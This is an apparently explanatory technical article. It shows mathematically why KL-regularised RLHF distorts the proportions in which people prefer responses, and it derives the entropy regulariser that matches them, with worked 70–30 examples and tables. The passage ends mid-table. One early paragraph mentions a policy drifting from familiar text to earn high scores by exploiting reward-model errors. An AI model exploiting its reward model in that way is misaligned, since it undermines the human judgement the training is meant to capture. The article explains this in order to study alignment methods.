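# Why KL-regularised RLHF misses a target distribution, and which regularisers hit it

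## Reward models, reference models and the distribution one wants to match

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summarising text, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The online textbook RLHF Book describes RLHF in current practice as one part of a longer process that also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results.

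Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. A designer might want the trained model to produce A every time, or to produce A about 70% of the time so that its output reflects the split in opinion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes up the second aim and shows that standard RLHF generally misses it, even when the reward model's scores reflect human preferences perfectly. The paper gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The menu should depend heavily on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that distorts the split gives the chain bad advice.

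### The three stages of training

For a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reinforcement learning term for this probability distribution is "policy". The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

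The usual recipe for training this policy comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses written by about 40 contractors. The resulting model follows instructions tolerably well and later serves as the reference model, π_ref.

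The next step was to train a reward model on human comparisons. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so comparisons are easier to collect at scale. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They then took a supervised model, removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number, the reward r(x,y), for any prompt x and response y.

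The last stage is policy optimisation. The language model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update, makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty holds the policy near the reference model. For each prompt, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

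where E denotes the average over responses drawn from the policy and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

with the sum running over all responses. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: the average uses the policy's own probabilities, so a response that the policy often produces and the reference model rarely does is expensive. (Logarithms here are natural ones throughout.)

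Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that drifts far enough from familiar text can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Nobody designed the penalty to reproduce the proportions in which people prefer things. InstructGPT also mixed some ordinary pretraining into this stage, which the analysis of the objective leaves out.

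The recipe worked well for its purpose. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But this win rate measures whether people like the typical output better, so a model could score very well while giving every user the majority's favourite answer.

### From comparisons to rewards

Annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed on about 77%. A reward model therefore needs some account of disagreement, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For two responses to the same prompt it sets

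P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Put differently, the difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A.

Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the data, where w marks the winner of a comparison and l the loser. For the pair that people split 70 to 30, write d for the reward difference r_A − r_B. The average loss is then −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.7. That gives

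r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847.

So the scores show how strongly A is preferred to B, and anyone with both scores can calculate the 70%. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons come from their true distribution, the global minimum of this loss recovers the true reward, though strictly only up to a constant. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between rewards, so the predicted preferences stay the same. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that the human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

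The data do fix the scale of the rewards, given an assumption about how people disagree. Doubling both scores in the example would double the gap to 1.695 and predict a split of roughly 84 to 16, which contradicts the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that choices made with logistic noise (Boltzmann noise, in that paper's vocabulary) reveal the size of reward differences, whereas choices made without noise reveal only the order of the rewards, so multiplying the rewards by any positive number fits equally well. The figure of 0.847 therefore depends on the logistic curve, and a different curve would turn the same 70% into a different gap.

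A single reward function also doesn't show where the 30% comes from. Seven people in ten might always choose A and the other three always choose B, or everyone might be nearly indifferent and pick A seven times in ten. The reward gap is 0.847 in both cases. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism, although real annotators differ in their values, expertise and attention.

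A prompt usually has far more than two possible responses, and for these the standard extension is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best response from the whole set, each with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks the best of what remains by the same rule, and so on down the list. The probability that a given response comes first is

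exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′))

where the sum runs over all the available responses y′. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Now add a third response, C, with the same reward as B. The probabilities of coming first become 7/13, 3/13 and 3/13, or about 54%, 23% and 23%. A's share has fallen, but the ratio of A to B is still 7 to 3. The model implies this for any set of alternatives: the odds between two responses never depend on what else is on offer. That is a substantive claim about people, and comparisons of A with B cannot test it, because C is absent from them.

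### The target

The Plackett–Luce formula describes how people choose. Xiao and colleagues propose using it as a specification for the model as well. They call a policy preference matching if, for every prompt,

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)).

For the prompt with two responses, this policy produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. The unknown constant in the rewards does not affect these probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Changing the scale of the rewards would change them, so the target depends on the logistic assumption.

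Below, "target distribution" means this preference-matching policy, not the reference model, unless the text names another. The two are easy to confuse because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model. But the reference model's probabilities come from pretraining text and written demonstrations. They reflect how common a phrasing is or how long the response is, and a sentence that is rare in text can still be the one most people would choose. The optimum under the KL penalty blends the two sets of probabilities, so it misses the target.

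In practice, Xiao and colleagues require their definition to hold only for prompts that have no single correct answer and where the response depends on opinion or taste. If 10% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, the model should not give that answer 10% of the time. Whether a model should match preference shares even on matters of opinion is a separate dispute.

### What happens with reward alone

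Even a good reward model does not lead the policy to the target distribution without a penalty or other extra term. Xiao and colleagues use the case where 51% of people prefer the first of two responses. The reward gap is then ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If p is the probability that the policy gives the first response, its expected reward is the second response's reward plus 0.04p. This rises with p, so the maximum is at p = 1, where the policy never gives the response that 49% of people prefer.

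Expected reward is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is largest when all the probability is on the response with the highest reward. (If several responses tie for the highest reward, any division among them is optimal.) The size of the gap between rewards doesn't change this optimum, so a majority of 51% and a majority of 99% lead to the same policy, and everything the reward model learned about proportions is lost. To make the policy spread its probability in the right way, the objective must include something besides expected reward.

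The natural measure of spread is entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. A policy that always gives the same response has entropy zero. With two responses, an even split has the highest entropy, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and the 70–30 split has entropy 0.611.

The running example uses the 70–30 pair with two reference models, one that gives A 90% of the time and one that gives A 10% of the time. The first resembles a case that Xiao and colleagues mention, in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a language model's preference is 90 to 10. The second favours B, the minority choice. The free constant allows B's reward to be set to zero, which makes A's reward 0.847 and gives the following values.

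| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward | Entropy | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 0.593 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Reference model favouring A | 90% | 0.763 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| Reference model favouring B | 10% | 0.085 | 0.325 | 0.794 |
| Optimum for reward alone | 100% | 0.847 | 0 | 0.357 |

The reference model that favours A already has a higher expected reward than the target. Any change from there that raises expected reward moves the policy further from the 70–30 split, and the reward-maximising policy ends up about three times as far from the target, by this measure, as the untrained reference model. A rising reward curve during training is therefore not evidence that the policy is approaching people's actual proportions.

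### Two idealisations

The exact results about which objective leads to which distribution assume that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses for every prompt, and that training finds the global optimum of the objective. Xiao and colleagues state both as working hypotheses. Under these assumptions, the neural network can be ignored. The problem becomes choosing, for each prompt separately, non-negative numbers π_1, …, π_k that add up to one, and ordinary calculus can solve it.

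Neither assumption holds for a real system. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can disturb another. PPO also works from a finite sample of responses and stops after a finite number of steps. The idealisations are still useful because they separate faults in the objective from faults in the training. If the best policy under an objective misses the target, a larger network or a better optimiser will only get closer to the wrong distribution. However, proving that the target is an objective's optimum does not guarantee that any given training run will reach it.

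## The optimum under a KL penalty, and why it misses the target

Maximising reward alone leads to a policy that gives the same response every time. The KL penalty prevents this because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference model can produce. A short derivation gives the exact form of that policy and shows how far it is from the target distribution.

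### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt and write out the KL term. Take β outside the average, and the objective becomes

β · E[r(x,y)/β + log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x)].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the first two terms combine into log[π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)]. The product inside the brackets is positive, but over all the responses these products don't generally add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), gives a probability distribution:

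π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting π* back into the objective gives

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the rewards and the reference model, but not on the policy, so training can only affect the first term on the right. That term reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the only maximiser. Xiao and colleagues credit this formula to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), who introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

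*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by calculus. Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, shows that at the optimum

r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

has the same value for every response. A response with a higher reward must therefore have gained more probability relative to the reference model. Training keeps the reference distribution and tilts it towards reward, so whatever imbalance the reference model started with is still there at the end.

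Under the rewritten objective, any other policy scores below the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π*. In the running example, 70% of people prefer A to B, β = 1, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time, so Z = 0.9 × 7/3 + 0.1 = 2.2 and the maximum is ln 2.2 ≈ 0.788. The reference model scores 0.763 without any training, while the 70–30 target, which matches people's preferences, scores only 0.439. An optimiser that started at the target would therefore move away from it.

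### Reference odds times preference odds

The formula is easier to read as odds. For any two responses, Z(x) cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a person prefers A to B. So

model odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

where all the odds are for A against B. This holds for every pair of responses, however many others there are.

With β = 1 and the reference model that favours A, the reference odds are 9 to 1 and the preference odds are 7 to 3. Their product is 21 to 1, so the optimum gives A 95.5% of the time. The reference model and the annotators both favour A, and the optimum combines the two preferences. The optimum's KL divergence from the target is 0.210, compared with 0.116 for the reference model, so training all the way to the optimum makes the match worse.

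With the reference model that gives A only 10% of the time, the odds of A are 1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27, so the trained policy gives A 20.6% of the time. Training has moved the policy towards the 70% target but left it far short, and the model still gives B about four times out of five even though seven people in ten prefer A. Some defend this optimum because the product of odds has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, but it doesn't give a designer who wants a 70–30 split that result.

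If the reference model gives A and B equally often, this bias disappears, but the one from β remains. With β = 0.1, the model odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,784 to 1, so A gets 99.98%. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 are typical in both RLHF and DPO, which means raising the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one response, and the optimum with β = 0.1 gives it 99.9999% of the time.

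Slocum and colleagues point out that the same thing happens where people barely care, as with two synonyms in a sentence. If 55% of people prefer one word, then with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the policy uses that word 88% of the time. At β = 0.01, it almost never uses the other word.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, with the KL penalty only opposing the collapse. The odds formula supports the second explanation of the sharpening, since without the penalty the model would give A 100% of the time. When β is small, the penalty is too weak to offset the reward. The penalty does cause the other error, the dependence on the reference model's probabilities.

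### Can tuning β fix the mismatch?

We can choose β freely, so some value might make the two errors cancel. The table gives A's share at the optimum for three reference models.

| β | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7% | 52.1% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| 0.278 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

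A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a very small β brings it close to always answering A. If the reference model answers A 90% of the time, A's share therefore lies between 90% and 100% for every positive β, so no β gives the 70% target. The same problem arises whenever the reference model already overstates the majority's share.

When the reference model is at 10%, only one value of β gives the 70% target. The factor (7/3)^(1/β) multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9, and the result must be 7 to 3, so the factor must equal 21 and β = ln(7/3)/ln 21 ≈ 0.278.

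Setting β = 0.278 is right only for that prompt. Suppose the majority response has the same 10% reference probability on a second prompt, but people split 60 to 40. The optimum then gives the majority response 32% of the time, so the minority response is still more likely. On a third prompt with the same reference probability and an 80 to 20 split, the optimum gives the majority response 94% of the time. Matching the preference splits on these two prompts would require β of about 0.156 and 0.387. Standard RLHF uses one β for all prompts, and working out the right value for each would require knowing both the preference odds and the reference odds.

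Even a separate β for each prompt fails once there are more than two responses. If people like a third response, C, as much as B, the preference odds between them are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. So if the reference model produces C twice as often as B, perhaps because C's wording is more common, the optimum does too, whatever the value of β.

The underlying difficulty is that β does two jobs. As Slocum and colleagues observe, the KL penalty combines an entropy term with a term for the reference model, and the whole objective equals

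E[r(x,y)] + β · entropy + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)].

Lowering β helps by weakening the reference model's influence, but it weakens the entropy bonus by the same factor. Raising β strengthens both. A designer can therefore reduce the reference model's biases only by making the policy more extreme wherever people have a preference.

### When the optimum does match

The two errors do cancel under one exact condition. The optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β) and the target to exp(r). Setting one proportional to the other and taking logarithms gives

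log π_ref(y|x) = (1 − 1/β) · r(x,y) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt.

If β = 1, the reward cancels and the reference model must be uniform over responses. Xiao and colleagues identify this case and add that no pretrained or fine-tuned language model comes close to it. A uniform distribution over token strings would produce almost only gibberish.

If β is below 1, the factor in front of the reward is negative, so the reference model must make the responses people prefer less likely than the alternatives, by exactly the right amount. At β = 0.1, it would have to produce A about once in 2,050 responses for training to end with A at 70%. If β is above 1, the reference model must already favour the preferred responses. At β = 2, it would have to produce A 60.4% of the time. As β grows, the required reference model approaches the target itself, and the change left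 for training to make shrinks to zero.

For any β other than 1, a reference model can also satisfy the condition for only one set of rewards. If opinion shifts from 70–30 to 60–40, a reference model that satisfied it no longer does. Only β = 1 with a uniform reference model satisfies it for every reward function, which agrees with a general theorem by Xiao and colleagues on the regularisers that match preferences.

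A better reference model would not solve the problem, because KL-regularised RLHF would damage even an exact match. If the reference model already matched people's preferences perfectly, its log-probabilities would equal the rewards up to a constant. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the optimum when the reward is the reference model's own log-probability. This optimum raises every reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to one. A perfect 70–30 model would end up at 84.5% for A with β = 1, and at 99.99% with β = 0.1.

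### Preference collapse

When the reference model is very lopsided, people's preferences barely affect the optimum. If 70% of people prefer A and β = 1, a reference model that gives A 99% of the time leads to an optimum that gives it 99.6% of the time. If the reference model gives A 1% of the time, the optimum gives it only 2.3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a response's probability at the optimum goes to zero or one because its reference probability does. They use the same term for the sharpening caused by a small β.

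The KL optimum can approach complete collapse without reaching it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a single response. But in the example with an 80–20 split, the minority response keeps a probability of only about one in a million, so hardly any user would ever see it.

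If the reference model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the optimum does too, no matter how high the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes a similar point about OAPL, a training method whose target is also a reward-tilted version of a frozen reference model. OAPL can keep or reweight the kinds of output already present in the reference model, but it can't add new ones.

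Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are, using two open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and calculated the first response's share of the pair's combined probability. Under the reference model, this share was very often close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly, so the imbalance had little basis in human preferences as the reward models had learned them.

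Xiao and colleagues are not sure of the cause but suggest response length. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by another factor below one, so long responses tend to be exponentially less probable. If a typical token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less probable, so the shorter response gets 99.9% of the pair's total probability. Length is probably not the only cause, because small differences in token probability also add up between responses of equal length. If two 100-token responses differ by 0.05 in average log-probability per token, one is about 148 times more probable than the other.

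The histograms cover the reference models and the reward models, so collapse in the trained policy is inferred from the formula. They also measure the probabilities and rewards of exact strings. A model that recommends coffee and tea equally often can word each recommendation in thousands of ways, and two of those wordings may differ enormously in probability. If every wording of a recommendation earned the same reward, the odds formula would apply to the recommendations themselves, using the reference model's odds between coffee and tea. Those odds could be quite balanced even when the odds between two strings are a million to one. The histograms therefore show that string probabilities are a poor guide to preferences, but they don't show how lopsided the models are about opinions.

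Reference models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured how often this happened with three reference models based on Llama-3-8B, using the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Stronger models made this error less often, but even the best of the three, which had already gone through preference training, made it in about 45% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

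The optimum reverses one of these pairs only if the reference odds against the preferred response exceed the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. For a 70–30 preference, the threshold is 7 to 3 at β = 1 and about 4,784 to 1 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore prevents most reversals of the majority's choice, but it nearly eliminates the minority's. Whole strings can cross even the higher threshold, since thirteen extra tokens in the preferred response, each with a probability of one half, would be enough.

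### Early stopping and imperfect rewards

Xiao and colleagues describe early stopping, which ends training before it reaches an overly extreme optimum, as a straightforward remedy that OpenAI appears to use. They argue that it can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the objective still has the same optimum.

In the running example, the effect of early stopping depends on the starting point. Suppose that A's share moves steadily from its reference value to its value at the optimum. With β = 1 and the reference model at 90%, the share rises to 95.5%, away from the 70% target, so the best time to stop is before the first step. With the reference model at 10%, the share rises only to 20.6%, so stopping early leaves it further from the target. If β = 0.1, the share rises from the same 10% to 99.8% and passes 70% on the way. Stopping at that moment would match the target on this prompt,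 but other prompts would reach their own targets at other moments. Early stopping has the same weakness as tuning β, because one setting has to work for every prompt.

Errors in the reward model are a better reason to choose a small or large β. Dividing the whole objective by β doesn't move its maximum, so KL-regularised RLHF is equivalent to maximising E[r/β] − KL(π‖π_ref). Choosing β = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling every reward and keeping β = 1. Everything above assumed a reward model with the correct scale, but Xiao and colleagues note that real reward models typically overfit their comparison data. They suggest that β may then be useful as a calibration parameter, with r/β closer to the true reward than r is.

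For example, if a reward model learned double the correct gap for the 70–30 pair, β = 2 would correct it. If it learned half the correct gap, it would predict about 60 to 40 and need β = 0.5. Using β = 1 would be a mistake in both cases.

This defence has limits. Rescaling the reward doesn't remove the reference odds, so a reference model that favours A by 9 to 1 still multiplies the corrected preference odds by nine. A single scale factor also can't correct a reward model that is overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others. And the values of β in common use would imply very large errors. For β = 0.1 to be a correction of scale, the learned gaps would have to be ten times too small, and the reward model would predict 52 to 48 for a pair that people split 70 to 30. Comparing its predictions with fresh human comparisons would immediately reveal an error that large.

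Slocum and colleagues give a separate reason to favour the majority somewhat. Annotators disagree on about 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, sharpening the distribution filters out mistakes, rather like a majority vote. How much sharpening this justifies depends on how much of the disagreement is error. That share will differ between questions of fact and questions of taste, but KL-regularised RLHF uses the same exponent, 1/β, for both.

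## The regularisers that match preferences exactly

KL-regularised RLHF starts with a penalty, which determines the optimum. Xiao and colleagues instead start with the target distribution and look for every regulariser R that makes it the optimum. Any such R must be −log π, with a weight of exactly one, plus optional terms that leave the optimum unchanged. The average of −log π under the policy is the policy's own entropy.

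### From the target to a differential equation

A regulariser is added to the reward, so a response earns r(x,y) + R(π(y|x)). Under the two idealisations (the policy can be any distribution, and training finds the global optimum), each prompt is a separate problem. Write π_1, …, π_k for the probabilities of the k possible responses and r_1, …, r_k for their rewards. The task is to maximise

Σ π_i · [r_i + R(π_i)]

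over non-negative numbers π_i that add up to one.

Suppose that every response has some probability at the maximum. Moving a little probability from one response to another then cannot raise the total, so the marginal gain must be the same for all of them. Differentiating the term for response i gives that marginal gain, and the first-order condition is

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = −λ

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. It has the same value for every i.

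The target must satisfy this condition. Since the target sets π_i = exp(r_i)/Σ exp(r_j), taking logarithms gives r_i = log π_i + c, where c is again the same for every response. Substituting for r_i leaves

R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = −log π_i + c′

with c′ = −c − λ. The individual rewards have dropped out, and what remains is a condition on R.

For one particular reward function, the condition applies only at the k probabilities in that function's target. But R has to work for every reward function, and other rewards produce other probabilities, so π_i can be anything between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat it as a free variable and differentiate both sides, which removes c′:

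πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

They call this the preference-matching differential equation.

We can differentiate only if c′ is the same for all reward functions. To show that it is, let h(π) = R(π) + πR′(π) + log π. By the condition, h takes the same value at every probability in a given target. If there are at least three responses, any two probabilities that add up to less than one can occur in the same target, so h is equal at both. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 cannot occur together, but each can occur alongside 0.1, so h is equal at those two as well. Therefore h must be constant.

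The argument fails when there are only two responses. The condition links 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.4, but not 0.7 to 0.6, so there are extra solutions. For example, adding (π − ½)³/π to R has no effect, because the two responses' contributions cancel. A language model always has more than two possible responses, so this exception only matters for toy cases such as the 70–30 pair.

To solve the equation, note that πR″ + 2R′ is the second derivative of the product πR. So (πR)″ = −1/π. Integrating once gives (πR)′ = −log π + a, and integrating again gives πR = −π log π + (a + 1)π + b. Dividing by π and renaming the constants,

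R(π) = −log π + C_1 + C_2/π.

The two constants can differ from prompt to prompt, because the whole derivation holds the prompt fixed.

### Checking that the target is the maximum

So far the argument rules out every other smooth regulariser. It does not show that the remaining ones work, since a point that satisfies first-order conditions could be a minimum or a saddle. The proof uses the same rearrangement that gave the optimum under the KL penalty. With both constants set to zero, it turns the objective into

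E[r(x,y) − log π(y|x)] = −KL(π‖target) + log Σ exp(r(x,y′)).

The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only at the target, so the target is the only maximiser. Restoring C_1 adds a constant to the objective. The C_2 term averages to Σ π_i · C_2/π_i = k·C_2, which is also constant as long as every response has nonzero probability.

In the running example, A's reward is 0.847 and B's is zero. If p is the probability of A, the derivative of expected reward plus entropy is

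0.847 − log[p/(1 − p)].

It is zero when the odds of A are exp(0.847), or 7 to 3, which gives p = 70%. The identity also implies that the objective and the KL divergence from the target sum to ln(10/3) ≈ 1.204 for any policy.

| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward plus entropy | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 1.204 | 0 |
| Reference model favouring A | 90% | 1.088 | 0.116 |
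| KL optimum from that reference model, β = 1 | 95.5% | 0.994 | 0.210 |
| Optimum for reward alone | 100% | 0.847 | 0.357 |
| Reference model favouring B | 10% | 0.410 | 0.794 |

Under this objective, a higher score always means a closer match. Starting from the reference model's 90%, training now lowers A's share to 70%, whereas the KL penalty with β = 1 raised it to 95.5%. The starting point does not affect the optimum because the reference model does not appear in the objective.

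### Letting the regulariser depend on the response

The theorem so far covers regularisers whose form varies with the prompt only. The KL penalty is not one of them. Written as a regulariser, it is

R(π) = −β log π + β log π_ref(y|x)

and its second term differs between responses to the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which each response i may have its own function R_i.

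The steps are the same as before. The first-order condition and the target together require (πR_i)′ = −log π + c′ for every i, with the same c′ throughout. One integration gives

R_i(π) = −log π + C_1 + C_{2,i}/π.

Each integration has its own constant, so C_2 may now vary with the response as well as the prompt. C_1 comes from the shared c′ and may vary only with the prompt.

C_1 has to be shared across responses because a bonus that goes to one response and not another works exactly like extra reward. If a designer added 1 to R for response B in the running example, B would effectively have a reward of 1 against A's 0.847, and A's share at the optimum would fall from 70% to 46%.

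The KL penalty breaks this rule. Its first term equals −log π only when β = 1. The other term is then log π_ref(y|x), which takes the place of C_1 and so must be the same for every response. That happens only when the reference model is uniform. Otherwise, the penalty gives larger bonuses to responses that the reference model produces more often. The reference model that gives A 90% of the time produces bonuses of −0.105 for A and −2.303 for B, which adds 2.197 to A's lead. The lead that would match human preferences is only 0.847.

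The formula for the KL optimum gave the same exception earlier. The theorem also shows that no other regulariser in this broad class can do better by using the reference model's probabilities differently, because the match is lost whenever those probabilities change the optimum.

Xiao and colleagues call the exceptional case "uniform-penalty RLHF". They think it might be useful when there are few possible responses, but impractical for language models because the number of responses is exponentially large. With the Llama models' 32,000-token vocabulary, there are about 10^450 strings of 100 tokens. The penalty differs from the entropy bonus only by the constant log(1/k), around −1,037 here, and the size of this constant doesn't matter because leaving it out does not move the optimum. The problem is that most of those strings are meaningless, and the entropy bonus gives unnatural output when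 applied directly to real text.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) introduces "preference matching" as a formal criterion for alignment and concludes that RLHF satisfies it. This seems to contradict the result that an objective with a KL penalty towards a non-uniform reference model cannot satisfy the definition used here for every reward function. The two results are compatible only if they apply the criterion to different objects, for example if one of them concerns RLHF without the reference model's influence.

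### What C_1 is good for

C_1 shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. The preference data don't determine that amount, so a designer can choose whatever value makes training easier.

Xiao and colleagues suggest subtracting the average reward of the reference model's responses to the prompt, which centres the rewards near zero and helps to stabilise training. Estimating that average for each prompt means generating and scoring many extra responses. Subtracting one average taken over all prompts, much as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, takes less computation but may not centre the rewards on each prompt. If rewards cluster around 5 on one prompt and −5 on another, the overall average is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

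The benefit comes from how training estimates the slope of the objective. Suppose the policy gives A and B equal probability, and the algorithm adjusts the log-odds of A after seeing a single response. The true slope is 0.212. With C_1 = 0, the algorithm estimates it as 0.770 if the response is A and −0.347 if it is B. With C_1 = 10, the estimates are 5.770 and −5.347. They still average 0.212, but the algorithm would need far more samples to estimate the slope accurately. With C_1 = −1.117, the estimate is 0.212 in both cases, so one sample is enough.

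Reinforcement learning researchers call such a constant a baseline. When there are many responses, no single baseline removes all the noise, but a sensible one removes much of it.

### What C_2 is good for, and when it does harm

C_2 can take a different value for every response, but these values do not affect the policy. Each response contributes π_i · C_{2,i}/π_i = C_{2,i} to the objective, whatever its probability, so the C_2 terms add up to a constant.

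That cancellation fails for a response with a probability of exactly zero. The policy never produces it, so it contributes nothing to an average over the policy's responses, and the total falls by C_{2,i}. Dropping the response therefore lowers the total if C_{2,i} is positive, and the target is still the best policy, but raises the total if C_{2,i} is negative.

In the running example, if C_2 = −0.5 for both responses, the target scores 1.204 − 1 = 0.204, while a policy that always gives A scores 0.847 − 0.5 = 0.347. Always giving A is therefore optimal, as it is under reward alone. The target scores higher than this policy only if C_2 is above −0.357, which is ln 0.7.

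In general, dropping a response whose target share is q incurs a penalty of −log(1 − q), which is roughly q when q is small. Even with C_2 = −0.001, dropping any response with a target share below about 0.1% is therefore a net gain, and in a space of 10^450 strings, nearly all responses fall below that share.

Xiao and colleagues allow C_2 to be any constant, and they set aside the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative on the grounds that the solution satisfies it automatically. For that to be safe, C_2 must not be too negative or the policy must be unable to drop responses. Their first idealisation lets the policy be any distribution, including one with zeros. A neural network that ends in a softmax, the function that usually turns its outputs into token probabilities, gives every string a positive probability in exact arithmetic, so for such a network the theorem holds as stated.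 (It also holds if one defines the term at zero probability by its limit, so that a dropped response still contributes C_2.)

A second error can come from how an algorithm computes the gradient. R depends on the policy, so a correct gradient has to account for how R changes as the policy changes. Many implementations instead treat the regulariser as a fixed number added to the reward. This is harmless for −log π, because the omitted part of the gradient averages to zero. For C_2/π, the omitted part exactly cancels the rest of the term's gradient, so leaving it out turns the term into a bonus for rare responses. With C_2 = 0.1, the running example then settles at 66.7% for A instead of 70%.

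Sampling makes the problem worse because 1/π is extremely large for a long string. Xiao and colleagues mention one way to limit this term, by setting C_{2,x,y} to a constant times the probability that some fixed model gives the response. The term then becomes a ratio of two probabilities, which stays moderate as long as the two models are similar. They leave open whether this has any practical advantage, so the obvious default is C_2 = 0.

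### One regulariser for every reward function

The theorems show that a regulariser of any other form fails for some reward function, but not necessarily for all. For a fixed set of rewards, the first-order condition restricts R only at the k probabilities in the corresponding target distribution, so R can take almost any shape between them.

Many other regularisers also give 70% in the running example. One is R(π) = −1.059π, which penalises a response in proportion to its probability. Expected reward plus this regulariser is a quadratic in p that peaks at exactly 70%. KL with β = 0.278 and a reference model at 10% also gave 70% for this pair. The table shows the linear penalty's results when people's preferences split differently.

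| People who prefer A | A's share with R = −log π | A's share with R = −1.059π |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 59.6% |
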